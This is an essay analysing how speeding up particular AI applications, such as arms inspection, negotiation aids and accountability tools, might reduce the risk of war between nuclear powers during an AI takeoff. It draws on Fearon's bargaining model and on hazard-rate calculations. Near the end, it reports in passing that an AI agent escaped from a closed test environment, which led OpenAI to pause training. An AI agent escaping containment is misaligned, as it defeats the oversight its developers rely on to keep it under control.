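# Differential technological development against war: choosing which AI applications to speed up

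## What the strategy is and why states go to war

Differential technological development is a strategy for making new technology less dangerous by changing the order in which it arrives. People who follow it try to speed up technologies that lower a risk relative to those that raise it. They assume that most dangerous inventions will come eventually, so they try to have defences ready first. For example, a vaccine that exists before an engineered virus escapes is far more useful than the same vaccine a year afterwards.

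The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the strategy, proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that when a technology promises large profits and many governments act independently, somebody will probably build it despite a ban. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still prevents most of the damage if a few people violate it, but a similarly imperfect ban on a machine that copies itself in the wild is nearly worthless, because a single violation could destroy humanity. On this view, people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, for instance by developing vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread.

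The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught defensive warfare to cities under threat. Sandberg also surveys attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none worked completely. Bans worked best where the equipment was large, costly and visible, where few people wanted the technology, and where one authority made the decisions. Advanced AI partly meets the first condition, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but it doesn't meet the other two.

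The strategy emphasises speeding technologies up because slowing one down means opposing everyone who wants it, and fails if one determined developer carries on, whereas speeding one up needs nobody's consent. These reasons come from *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought calls its narrower version of the strategy "differential application development", which means speeding up particular uses of AI, such as a negotiation aid, while leaving the progress of the underlying models largely alone. Bostrom (2002) took a broader approach and included superintelligence itself among the technologies to speed up, since it could advise on policy and help to build defences. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) later recast the general idea as a principle of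 responsible innovation.

### Cotton-Barratt's proposal

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applied the strategy to war. The essay is about what happens to the peace between nuclear powers during an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than before. Someone who knew only that a takeoff would be disruptive might think it as likely to cut the risk of all-out war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Even then, the expected risk would rise. If the yearly chance of war is 0.5 per cent (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), a tenfold fall takes it to 0.05 per cent and a tenfold rise takes it to 5 per cent. The average of the two is about 2.5 per cent, five times the starting point.

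Peace could fail in two ways. Cotton-Barratt calls the first "fundamental instability", in which no peaceful arrangement exists that all sides want to keep. This might happen if new sensors or weapons destroyed second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. It might also happen if one country were about to outmatch the rest of the world and could not credibly promise not to disempower the others. The second is "failure to navigate", in which a good arrangement exists but leaders do not reach it. They may misread their position and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or the workable deal may be so unfamiliar and complex that nobody learns to trust it in time.

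Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier danger to reduce, and lists three ordinary remedies: better analysis for decision-makers, public language that treats the transition as a shared problem, and early agreements about sharing the power that AI brings. One reader, Juan Garcia, objected that efforts to change what people know and believe had done little in pandemics compared with practical help. Cotton-Barratt replied that war depends on a small number of decision-makers, who are typically more receptive to arguments than the general public. That may be true of advisers and analysts, but it is less obviously true of a head of government in the middle of a crisis.

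The fourth remedy, differential technological development, is to build AI tools that change the situation itself, early enough for rivals to come to trust them. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before such tools are ready, so having them sooner might shorten the dangerous period. Which tools to build depends on why states fight, and the essay relies on a classic political science article to explain this.

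### Why rational states would fight at all

War harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing to its eventual settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they fight anyway. The usual explanations are that no world government exists to stop them, or that each side expected to gain more than it lost. These explain why a state might prefer war to the status quo, but not why it would prefer war to a deal.

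Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 to each. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width of 20 is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B), where p is A's chance of winning and the c terms are the costs of war.

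The result needs three fairly mild assumptions. First, there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. Third, the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

### Private information

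Now suppose B believes A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and will accept nothing less. A knows the chance is 0.6 and still wants at least 50. The demands add up to 110 but the prize is only 100, so no split satisfies both.

If state A tells state B how strong it is, B has reason to doubt it, because B knows that A would like to seem strong whether or not it is. Private information, which is what one side knows about its strength or resolve and the other cannot verify, therefore persists even after much talking. In a simple bargaining model, Fearon proves that an announcement that requires no sacrifice changes neither the demands nor the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that some bluster from St Petersburg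 was certain.

A state may be unable to prove its strength to a rival without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and had based a plan on it. The Russians would not have believed a bare claim of strength, and explaining the plan would have ruined it. Arms control has a similar problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival.

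A takeoff would give states more secrets to keep, and those secrets would matter more. A country with a new weapon could hardly demonstrate it on a small scale without letting its rivals study it and respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

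Fearon questioned, though, whether hidden strength often causes wars. If it did, the records of past crises should show leaders reasoning that a rival who will not back down must be stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case. Leaders often revise their view of a rival's resolve, but apparently not of its strength. They may disagree about who would win mostly because it is hard to work out what the known facts imply. If so, tools that help analyze those facts would be more useful than tools for inspecting a rival's forces.

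The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty. In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she sees much of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, and argues that faster development could be stabilising because it would shorten that period. But it would also make power shift faster, and a fast shift can cause a war even when states hide nothing from each other.

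### Promises that will not hold

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and both sides know that it will be 0.9 next year. A can reopen any split they sign now once it is stronger. War will then be worth 80 to A, so B can keep at most 20. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks, although both sides would have preferred a lasting split of 60 for A and 40 for B, and A would gladly have promised one. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. B may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion next year because, in Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept.

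A could pay in advance by letting B have the whole prize until the shift comes. If the prize is an income that flows evenly over time, and a fraction f of it falls due before the shift, B collects 100f by then. Afterwards, if war still costs each side 10, B can keep at most 20 − 10f. The two amounts together reach 30, which is what B expects from fighting now, only when f is at least one ninth. Similarly, in Fearon's general model, if B's expected decline is too steep relative to its costs of war, even giving B everything in the meantime is not enough to prevent war. A has time to buy B off if the shift is slow, but may not in a takeoff.

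Rewards for striking first create another commitment problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.45 if it waits for B to attack. A then wants at least 60 not to attack and B wants at least 45, so again no split of 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. More plausibly, it narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, so other problems can more easily prevent a deal. The same caution applies to preventive motives. In 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they also hoped that Russia would back down.

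Cotton-Barratt observes that states now keep many promises because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. Other states could not later punish a country that was far enough ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) find two difficulties for a United States that wanted to reassure its rivals. Rivals can learn little from its conduct today about how it would behave once nothing constrained it, and a penalty for breaking a promise that looks heavy now may be trivial compared with what a dominant country could take. Intentions also change with a new government or the experience of power, so a sincere promise may not outlast the people who made it.

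The failures in the example depend on war costing each side only 10, and they would disappear if it cost each side 50. Even with its mistaken estimate, B would settle for 20, and A would settle for 10. B would also rather end up with nothing after the shift than fight now for 40 − 50 = −10. Nuclear deterrence raises the cost of war in this way today, which is why second-strike capability matters so much. Some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or perfect missile defence. James Fearon, in a recent essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence were behind them. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues more bluntly that if 5 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal survived a first strike, it could still do the United States unacceptable damage.

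These are good reasons to think a disarming strike is unlikely to work, but weaker reasons to think nobody will start a war over the prospect of one. The costs in the formula are relative to the stakes, so the same devastation will deter a government less if it believes its survival is in question. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, but they take preventive war seriously because a perceived threat may be enough to start one. Rendall and colleagues think disbelief offers some protection, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and disbelief will offer less protection as AI improves.

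### Issues that nobody can divide

The remaining rational cause is an indivisible issue, such as which of two princes takes a throne. Fearon gives it little weight, because states can usually add side-payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such cases are really commitment problems. Two states can agree to draw lots, but somebody then has to make the loser hand over the prize. A takeoff might produce new disputes of this type. Cotton-Barratt imagines one state that will not tolerate powerful AI anywhere while others are set on building it.

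### What the rational model leaves out

Fearon sets aside two causes of war, simple error and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm, though he grants that both are important in practice. Cotton-Barratt includes both and adds national pride.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes a recurring error in which aggressors persuade themselves that new technology or a clever plan will bring a quick victory. Its examples are Germany in 1914 and 1941, the United States in Iraq in 2003, and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. AI could encourage the same belief, for example by seeming to offer a fast way to eliminate an enemy's leadership. During a takeoff, leaders would have to judge unprecedented weapons under stress, with more such weapons due within the year.

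Some leaders gain from war, and AI might make this problem worse by removing the checks on them. A dictator who needs soldiers and officials has to keep some of them content. Cotton-Barratt worries that powerful AI could let such a ruler hope to govern without human support, and that elected leaders might also stop expecting elections to decide their future. National pride makes leaders willing to accept fewer settlements, particularly those that give some sovereignty to an international body, though it probably does not start wars by itself. A frightening period of change could strengthen national pride.

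Cotton-Barratt links the rational causes to fundamental instability and the irrational ones to failure to navigate, but the categories match only loosely. In the private-information example, a good split exists and the two sides miss it, which looks much more like a failure to navigate. The distinction matters in practice because better information can help the sides find a deal they missed, but can't stop A from breaking a deal it will have every reason to break.

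### Matching tools to causes

Cotton-Barratt proposes at least one kind of AI tool for each cause.

| Cause of war | Kind of tool proposed | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | AI arms inspection; AI-aided espionage into how far a rival's capabilities have got | Gives each side believable facts while exposing few other secrets |
| Commitment problem | Treaties with an AI agent as arbiter, backed by powers of enforcement | Holds states to promises where no higher authority exists |
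| Indivisible issue | AI search through possible deals | Finds a way to divide or trade what looked indivisible |
| Error | Aids to analysis and to negotiation | Helps leaders to understand their position and find terms that suit both sides |
| Leaders who gain while others pay | Tools for democratic accountability | Puts individual decisions under closer scrutiny |
| National pride | AI-driven education or persuasion | Could weaken pride as a motive, or strengthen it |

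Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some of these tools have drawbacks as well as benefits. For example, AI that defends against espionage would restore the secrecy that AI espionage removes. The treaty arbiter is furthest from use because rivals are far from trusting an AI agent with that much authority. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) later widened the proposal beyond war to tools for understanding, coordination and countering specific risks.

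Cotton-Barratt guesses that the most promising tools are AI-mediated arms inspection, automated negotiation and tools that help democracies hold their leaders accountable. The essay's summary gives a different list, which includes decision-making aids and artificial judges alongside democratic accountability. The three tools would leave the commitment problem mostly unsolved. AI inspection could show B that A is keeping to a limit on its growth, and automated negotiation could help the two agree on such a limit. But if A's rise to 0.9 is certain and both sides know it, neither tool gives B a reason to wait.

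## Working out when a tool must be ready and what a speed-up is worth

A tool that acts on the right cause of war can't prevent a war that starts before the tool is ready. The period of elevated risk starts when AI raises the yearly chance of war and ends when tools that rivals trust lower it again. A simple model shows how much shortening this period is worth, and which side effects would cancel the gain.

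### The yearly risk and the dates that change it

The model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a war starts, given that none has started yet. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of six years of peace is 0.97 to the sixth power, or 83.3 per cent. It is easier to add up the hazards from different periods and take the exponential of minus the total. Here the six yearly rates add up to 0.18, and exp(−0.18) is 83.5 per cent. The two results differ slightly because the exponential treats the risk as continuous.

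Suppose the yearly rate starts at h0 and rises to h1 in year S, when AI begins to upset relations between rivals. It falls to h2 in year T, when the rivals trust a tool enough to act on its results. Then, for some later year H:

total hazard = h0·S + h1·(T − S) + h2·(H − T)

chance of war by year H = 1 − exp(−total hazard)

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. The yearly rate is 0.5 per cent at first, 3 per cent in the dangerous period and 1 per cent afterwards, and the count stops at year 12.

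| Case | S | T | Total hazard | Chance of war by year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 2 | 8 | 0.23 | 20.5% |
| Tool two years sooner | 2 | 6 | 0.19 | 17.3% |
| Tool two years sooner, danger one year sooner | 1 | 6 | 0.215 | 19.3% |
| Tool two years sooner, danger two years sooner | 0 | 6 | 0.24 | 21.3% |

Delaying the tool by a year replaces a year at 1 per cent with a year at 3 per cent, which adds h1 − h2, or 0.02, to the total hazard. Bringing the danger forward by a year adds h1 − h0, or 0.025. The last case is therefore worse than doing nothing. The dangerous period still lasts six years but starts two years earlier, so two quiet years at 0.5 per cent become two years at 1 per cent. Bringing the tool forward by two years breaks even if it also brings the danger forward by 1.6 years.

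Near the starting case, speeding a tool up by a year lowers the chance of war by about 1.6 percentage points, and speeding it up by a month lowers it by about 0.13, or one chance in 750. That is a large benefit for a single month, given the harm a nuclear war would do. But these figures are for a tool that causes the whole fall from 3 per cent to 1. A tool responsible for a tenth of the fall is worth a tenth as much, and if the project has only an even chance of succeeding, its expected value is half that.

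Nobody has measured h1, and Cotton-Barratt is not confident in any estimate of the absolute risk. But the value of the speed-up depends mostly on the average of h1. If h1 is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, the two-year speed-up is worth nothing in the first case and 5.9 points in the second. The average of 2.9 points is close to the 3.2 points it would be worth if h1 were known to be 3 per cent. It matters much more whether the tool would lower the rate at all.

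### Trust has a date too

T is the year in which rivals trust the tool, which may be long after it is built. If they need three years of experience with an inspection system and the danger begins in year 2, the system should have started running a year ago. If they trusted it by year 2, there would be no period of elevated risk, and the chance of war by year 12 would be 10.4 per cent. A year saved in winning trust is worth as much as a year saved in engineering. In a conversation on Forethought's podcast about speeding up such tools, Vaintrob repeatedly raised the worry that people would not adopt them.

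Only the counterfactual speed-up counts, meaning how much earlier the tool arrives than it would have without the effort. Forethought warns that this may be small, because companies may fill the same gap, better models may make the early work obsolete, and automation may later make it trivial to repeat. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that an effort could speed up applications with obvious commercial value by a few weeks or months, and those that few customers want or that are harder to imagine by many months or even years. They find it hard to picture anyone speeding up a key application by decades.

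A speed-up can still be valuable if others soon catch up. In the table's second case, the hazard rate from year 8 onwards is the same with or without the effort, and the whole gain comes from years 6 and 7. But an effort is worthless if others catch up before anyone would use the tool. A negotiation aid that is two years ahead of its competitors in year 1 and level with them by year 4 changes nothing if rivals won't trust any such aid until year 8.

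### One dangerous passage

In the model, danger builds up over time, but some dangers come all at once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which belong to a particular transition and disappear once it is over. Going through the transition faster does not reduce a step risk much, just as running across a minefield is not much safer than walking.

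Suppose, again with invented figures, that the danger lies in one crisis, when a country is about to gain the ability to disarm its rival. The crisis has a 15 per cent chance of leading to war if the two sides have no trusted tool and a 5 per cent chance if they have one. If it comes in year 7, having the tool in year 6 instead of year 8 cuts the risk by ten percentage points. If it comes in year 5 or year 9, the same speed-up does not change the risk.

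A planner won't know the date of the crisis in advance. If it is equally likely at any time between year 2 and year 12, speeding up a tool by two years has a one-in-five chance of making it ready for a crisis it would otherwise have missed, and is worth two points on average. Uncertainty therefore makes a step risk look like a state risk, with every year of speed-up worth the same. The two still differ when everything speeds up together. If the crisis and the tool both come two years sooner, the crisis is as risky as before.

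An AI takeoff probably contains both types of risk. Leaders who don't understand new weapons can make a fatal mistake in any year, so the risk accumulates over time. The temptation to attack before a rival pulls decisively ahead is more like a one-time danger, so the tool has to be in place beforehand.

### Whether faster progress is safer in general

If the danger builds up over time, the best plan may be to speed up all technology and get through the dangerous years quickly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best-known formal argument for this. It concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The chance of survival has the same exponential form as in the war model, exp(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time.

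In the simplest version, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Because civilisation passes through each level once, the risk can be summed level by level:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk there. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Acceleration therefore either helps or makes no difference. In the war example, likewise, if everything happened twice as fast, with the danger in year 1 and the trusted tool in year 4, the chance of war by year 12 would fall from 20.5 to 16.1 per cent. But if the rate stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of war would still reach 65 per cent by year 100.

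Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate could approach zero because safety is a luxury. They imagine a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption means less to them and staying alive means more, so the planner buys more safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Survival has a positive chance only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

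In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the jump removes only ten years of low risk, but many people would expect the jump to reduce the chance of survival.

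The result depends on all the relevant technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A multiplied by a safety factor that improves on its own fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. In the second case, only the dangerous side has sped up. An AI takeoff might have the same effect if machines design weapons faster than governments learn to trust inspectors. In the war example, bringing the danger forward to year 1 while trust still takes until year 8 raises the chance of war to 22.5 per cent.

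Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risks, which a reader had raised in the discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The reader thought that if growth stopped, risk should drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous, and that rushing through every invention at once should not make the dangers vanish. In the 2024 paper, the hazard rate can depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk however quickly it follows the last, so speed makes no difference. Faster progress is safer when ζ is below 1 and more dangerous when ζ is above 1, because inventions then carry more risk if they arrive together than if they arrive one at a time. If a planner already spends heavily on safety, the threshold above which speed adds risk is higher, rising from 1 to 5 with the values in their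 simulation. They warn that this relies on safety measures where the same spending covers several experiments, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases, rather than measures that each laboratory needs separately, such as safety equipment.

The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* is that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks stagnation would be safe, but a poor guide to war between rivals, mainly because the model has only one planner. If two governments grow richer and each buys missiles for its own safety, each makes the other less safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the benefit from policy may shrink or reverse if policy is not optimal, and competing governments are a clear example of non-optimal policy.

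Expectations also affect rivals differently from the planner in their model. News of faster future growth makes the planner more careful at once, because there is more to lose. But news that one side will soon grow much faster can make its rival attack now, because the commitment problem is harder to solve when power shifts quickly. So ζ could easily be above 1 for this kind of war, and the general case for speed does not apply to it.

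The two models also cover different events. Cotton-Barratt thinks a nuclear war would probably leave most people alive and most technology intact, but would make the surviving powers more hostile and more inclined to rush towards powerful AI. The war model stops at the first war, so it omits these later effects. Including them would make avoiding that war worth more.

### Why a few months might matter

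Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could be crucial, because it could reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and its remedy arrive. The argument depends on how fast AI is changing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, if an inspectorate's approved model were six months old, the newest model's time horizon would be about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2).

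That figure is fairly solid as a measure of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons themselves are much less certain. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

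It is less clear what a factor of 3.2 means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of task length, so this unevenness matters less for today's models. A bigger problem is that performance on software tasks may be a poor guide to how well AI can judge a rival's intentions.

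A defence can become possible before the matching attack but be ready after it. Suppose that a model needs a time horizon of 100 hours to run an effective defence and 200 hours to mount the attack, so the defence becomes possible 3.6 months earlier. If attackers need two months to put the new capability to use and defenders need six, the attack is ready 5.6 months after the defence first became possible. The defence is ready at 6 months, about twelve days too late. Speeding up the defence by one month would make it ready first.

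This claim is about step risk, and it applies best to tools that work without anyone else's consent, such as software that repairs security flaws. If an inspection system is ready two weeks before a new weapon, a rival will not yet trust it when the weapon arrives. For tools that need a rival's trust, being first by a few weeks does little, and the benefit builds up with each month gained, as in the hazard model.

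### Speeding up a tool may speed up AI itself

The table's last two cases show that work on protective tools can undo its own benefit if it brings the dangerous period closer. Forethought replies to this objection that applications such as automated negotiation are peripheral to AI progress. They might speed up AI by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, but they would also slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The net effect is probably very small.

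The break-even figure supports this for most tools. With the invented rates, a project that brings a tool forward by two years would have to bring the danger forward by more than 1.6 years to do harm overall. A negotiation aid seems unlikely to do that, because many larger forces are already pushing AI forward. But if the speed-up is only two months, the break-even is about seven weeks, and a project that helps automate research in general might bring the danger forward by more than that. Forethought accepts that automating research in one field may help automate it in others. In such cases it proposes comparing the benefit of having the application early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

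Forethought expects this comparison to shift in favour of building, because going without AI tools will do more harm as AI applications shape more of what matters. That seems right for tools that help people cope with AI. But a tool can also make the danger arrive sooner without affecting AI progress. Software that helps inspectors find undeclared missile sites could also help a general plan a first strike, and a project should count that shift in S as well.

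### A rival may strike before the tool arrives

Cotton-Barratt observes that if a new technology were about to make a disarming first strike possible, some states might have a reason to start a war before it was ready. If attack had become much easier than defence, even the leading country might attack to stop a rival from developing something destructive. So S is the year leaders begin to fear a technology, which may be earlier than the year it works.

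Protective technology can cause the same fear. If a missile shield would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9, B has as much reason to attack before A finishes it as if A were building a weapon. Suppose expecting the tool raises the yearly rate of war from 3 to 4 per cent in the two years before it arrives. Bringing the tool forward to year 6 then leaves the chance of war at 18.9 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent without that rise. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chance is 20.5 per cent, and bringing the tool forward no longer seems to have any benefit.

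However, if the tool's approach is provocative, it would also have been provocative in years 6 and 7, before an arrival in year 8, and this calculation leaves that out. The effort only moves the two tense years earlier, so the speed-up keeps its full value. The objection holds when the effort makes the arrival more provocative than it would have been, for instance if A alone gets the shield in year 6, when both sides would otherwise have had one by year 8. A faster arrival also leaves less time to compensate B.

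So the objection is more about who gets the tool than when. An inspection system or a crisis hotline that serves both sides leaves A's chance of winning at 0.6 and gives B no reason to attack. A state whose bluff depends on secrecy might still press its demands before the inspectors come, but it probably wouldn't start a war it expects to lose. Cyber defence is a harder case, because it often protects whoever installs it first, and offering it to the other side at the same time may require sharing things neither side wants to share.

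### Slowing the dangerous side

In the model, delaying the danger by a year is worth more than having the tool a year sooner, because h1 − h0 is larger than h1 − h2. People who would rather slow down dangerous AI therefore have a point. Using the same invented rates as before:

| Case | S | T | Chance of war by year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger two years later, tool on time | 4 | 8 | 16.5% |
| Danger and tool both two years later | 4 | 10 | 19.7% |
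| Danger two years later, tool two years sooner | 4 | 6 | 13.1% |
| Danger waits until rivals trust the tool | 8 | 8 | 7.7% |

A general slowdown may delay the tool too, since many of these tools depend on better AI. The second row shows how much of the benefit is lost in that case. The dangerous period starts later but lasts just as long. A slowdown does most good if people use the extra time for things that don't need better AI, such as negotiating inspection rules and getting used to them.

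Cotton-Barratt thinks that anything that persistently slowed AI would help, but that such actions are hard to find. Temporary pauses are riskier because progress may be more explosive when the pause ends, and some states may carry on in secret. In the table's first row, the benefit of a two-year delay disappears if the yearly rate in the dangerous period rises from 3 per cent to 4.25 per cent. Cotton-Barratt still believes a well-timed pause could definitely help if leaders used it to reach a shared understanding of their situation.

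A recent industry proposal ties the delay to progress on safety instead of to the calendar. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In the same OpenAI piece, Altman and Brockman still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

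If such a rule worked for war, it would produce something like the last row of the table, by far the best case, where the danger cannot begin until the remedy is ready. The proposal falls short of that because it concerns companies, and its safeguards are meant to keep people in control of AI. A model could have those safeguards and still give one country a frightening military advantage. To prevent war, governments would have to make further progress depend on something their rivals trust, such as a working inspection system.

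Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that didn't. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost". One company can accept that disadvantage for a while, but rival governments are unlikely to accept it for years unless each can see that the other has stopped too. A lasting slowdown would therefore need some of the tools that the strategy aims to speed up.

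## Judging AI for arms inspection

Rivals that agreed to slow down AI, or to limit any other source of military power, would each need to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Cotton-Barratt is hopeful about using AI for this, but research on arms control gives reasons for caution. AI makes it easier for states to watch each other from outside, but it may also make them less willing to let each other's inspectors in.

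### What inspection can fix

Inspection can correct a mistaken belief about strength. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war, B believed it was 0.3, and their demands added up to more than the prize. Inspectors would only have had to raise B's estimate to 0.4. B would then have put its own chance of winning at 0.6 and valued war at 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. A also wanted 50, so an even split would have been just enough for both.

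Fearon doubted that hidden strength causes many wars, so inspection may do more good by easing the fear that a rival will sign a limit and secretly exceed it. B can accept a limit if it would discover cheating early enough to respond, because A then gains little by cheating. This partly solves the commitment problem, but only where B has a response that works. If A could gain a decisive lead in a month and B needed a year to catch up, B could not respond in time even if its inspectors detected the cheating.

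No inspection removes all doubt. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the aim of good verification as avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. For example, if inspections let a government rule out 500 hidden missiles, but not five, it doesn't need to arm itself against 500.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the transparency-security trade-off to explain why states often refuse inspections that would seem to help both sides. To show that a base holds no banned missiles, a state has to reveal where the base is, which lets a rival target it. Inspectors also notice things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a navy that lets foreigners look at one battleship has to worry about whatever else they see at the port, and even about the dust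 on their shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely gathered intelligence, and both governments quietly accepted it.

A deal therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that it changes who would win a war. Suppose ending an arms race is worth 10 to A, and B must visit six of A's sites to catch cheating in time. If each visit lowers A's security by 1, the deal leaves A better off by 4. If each visit lowers it by 2, the six visits lower it by 12, and A prefers the arms race.

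Now suppose AI gives B the same assurance from four visits instead of six, but B also learns more from each one. If A's loss per visit rises from 1 to 2, A loses 8 in total and still accepts. If it rises to 3, A loses 12 and refuses, so better monitoring prevents a deal that ordinary inspectors could have supported. An inspection tool has to reduce the access inspectors need by more than it increases what they can learn from that access.

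### Three tests for a monitoring technology

Vaynman proposes judging a new technology by what it lets a state see on its own, whether a state can show that it is limiting what it collects, and how the technology affects concealment.

A satellite photographs a base whether or not a treaty exists, so using the picture to check a treaty does not further reduce the host's security. A state that can see more on its own can sign more agreements without asking for access.

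Where inspectors need access, the host wants proof that they are collecting only what the treaty allows. A host can set an inspector's route and hours, but it can't control what the inspector looks at or know what they remember. A fixed camera is better, because both sides can agree on its angle and resolution. Old equipment can also be better than new, because both sides know what it can do.

Technology that helps states hide things can hinder arms inspection or help it. Inspectors need more access if cheats can hide violations more easily, but an honest state can let inspectors in more safely if it can hide secrets that the treaty doesn't cover.

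AI is good at analyzing data that a state can collect on its own. Intelligence agencies collect more images than their analysts can study, and software can search them for mobile missiles. It can also detect a small nuclear test in a large volume of seismic data. Vaynman warned in 2021 that such systems fail in strange ways on unfamiliar data, but models have improved a great deal since then, so this objection is now weaker.

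AI does worst on demonstrable limits. A host used to know roughly what it had to hide, but if the inspecting state can combine thousands of scraps of data, the host can no longer tell which harmless-looking detail gives something away. The inspecting state could try to reassure the host by showing how its software works, but that would expose methods it probably also uses for military purposes, and even the owner of a neural network can't fully explain what it does. Progress in AI makes this worse, because a more capable model can infer more from the same data.

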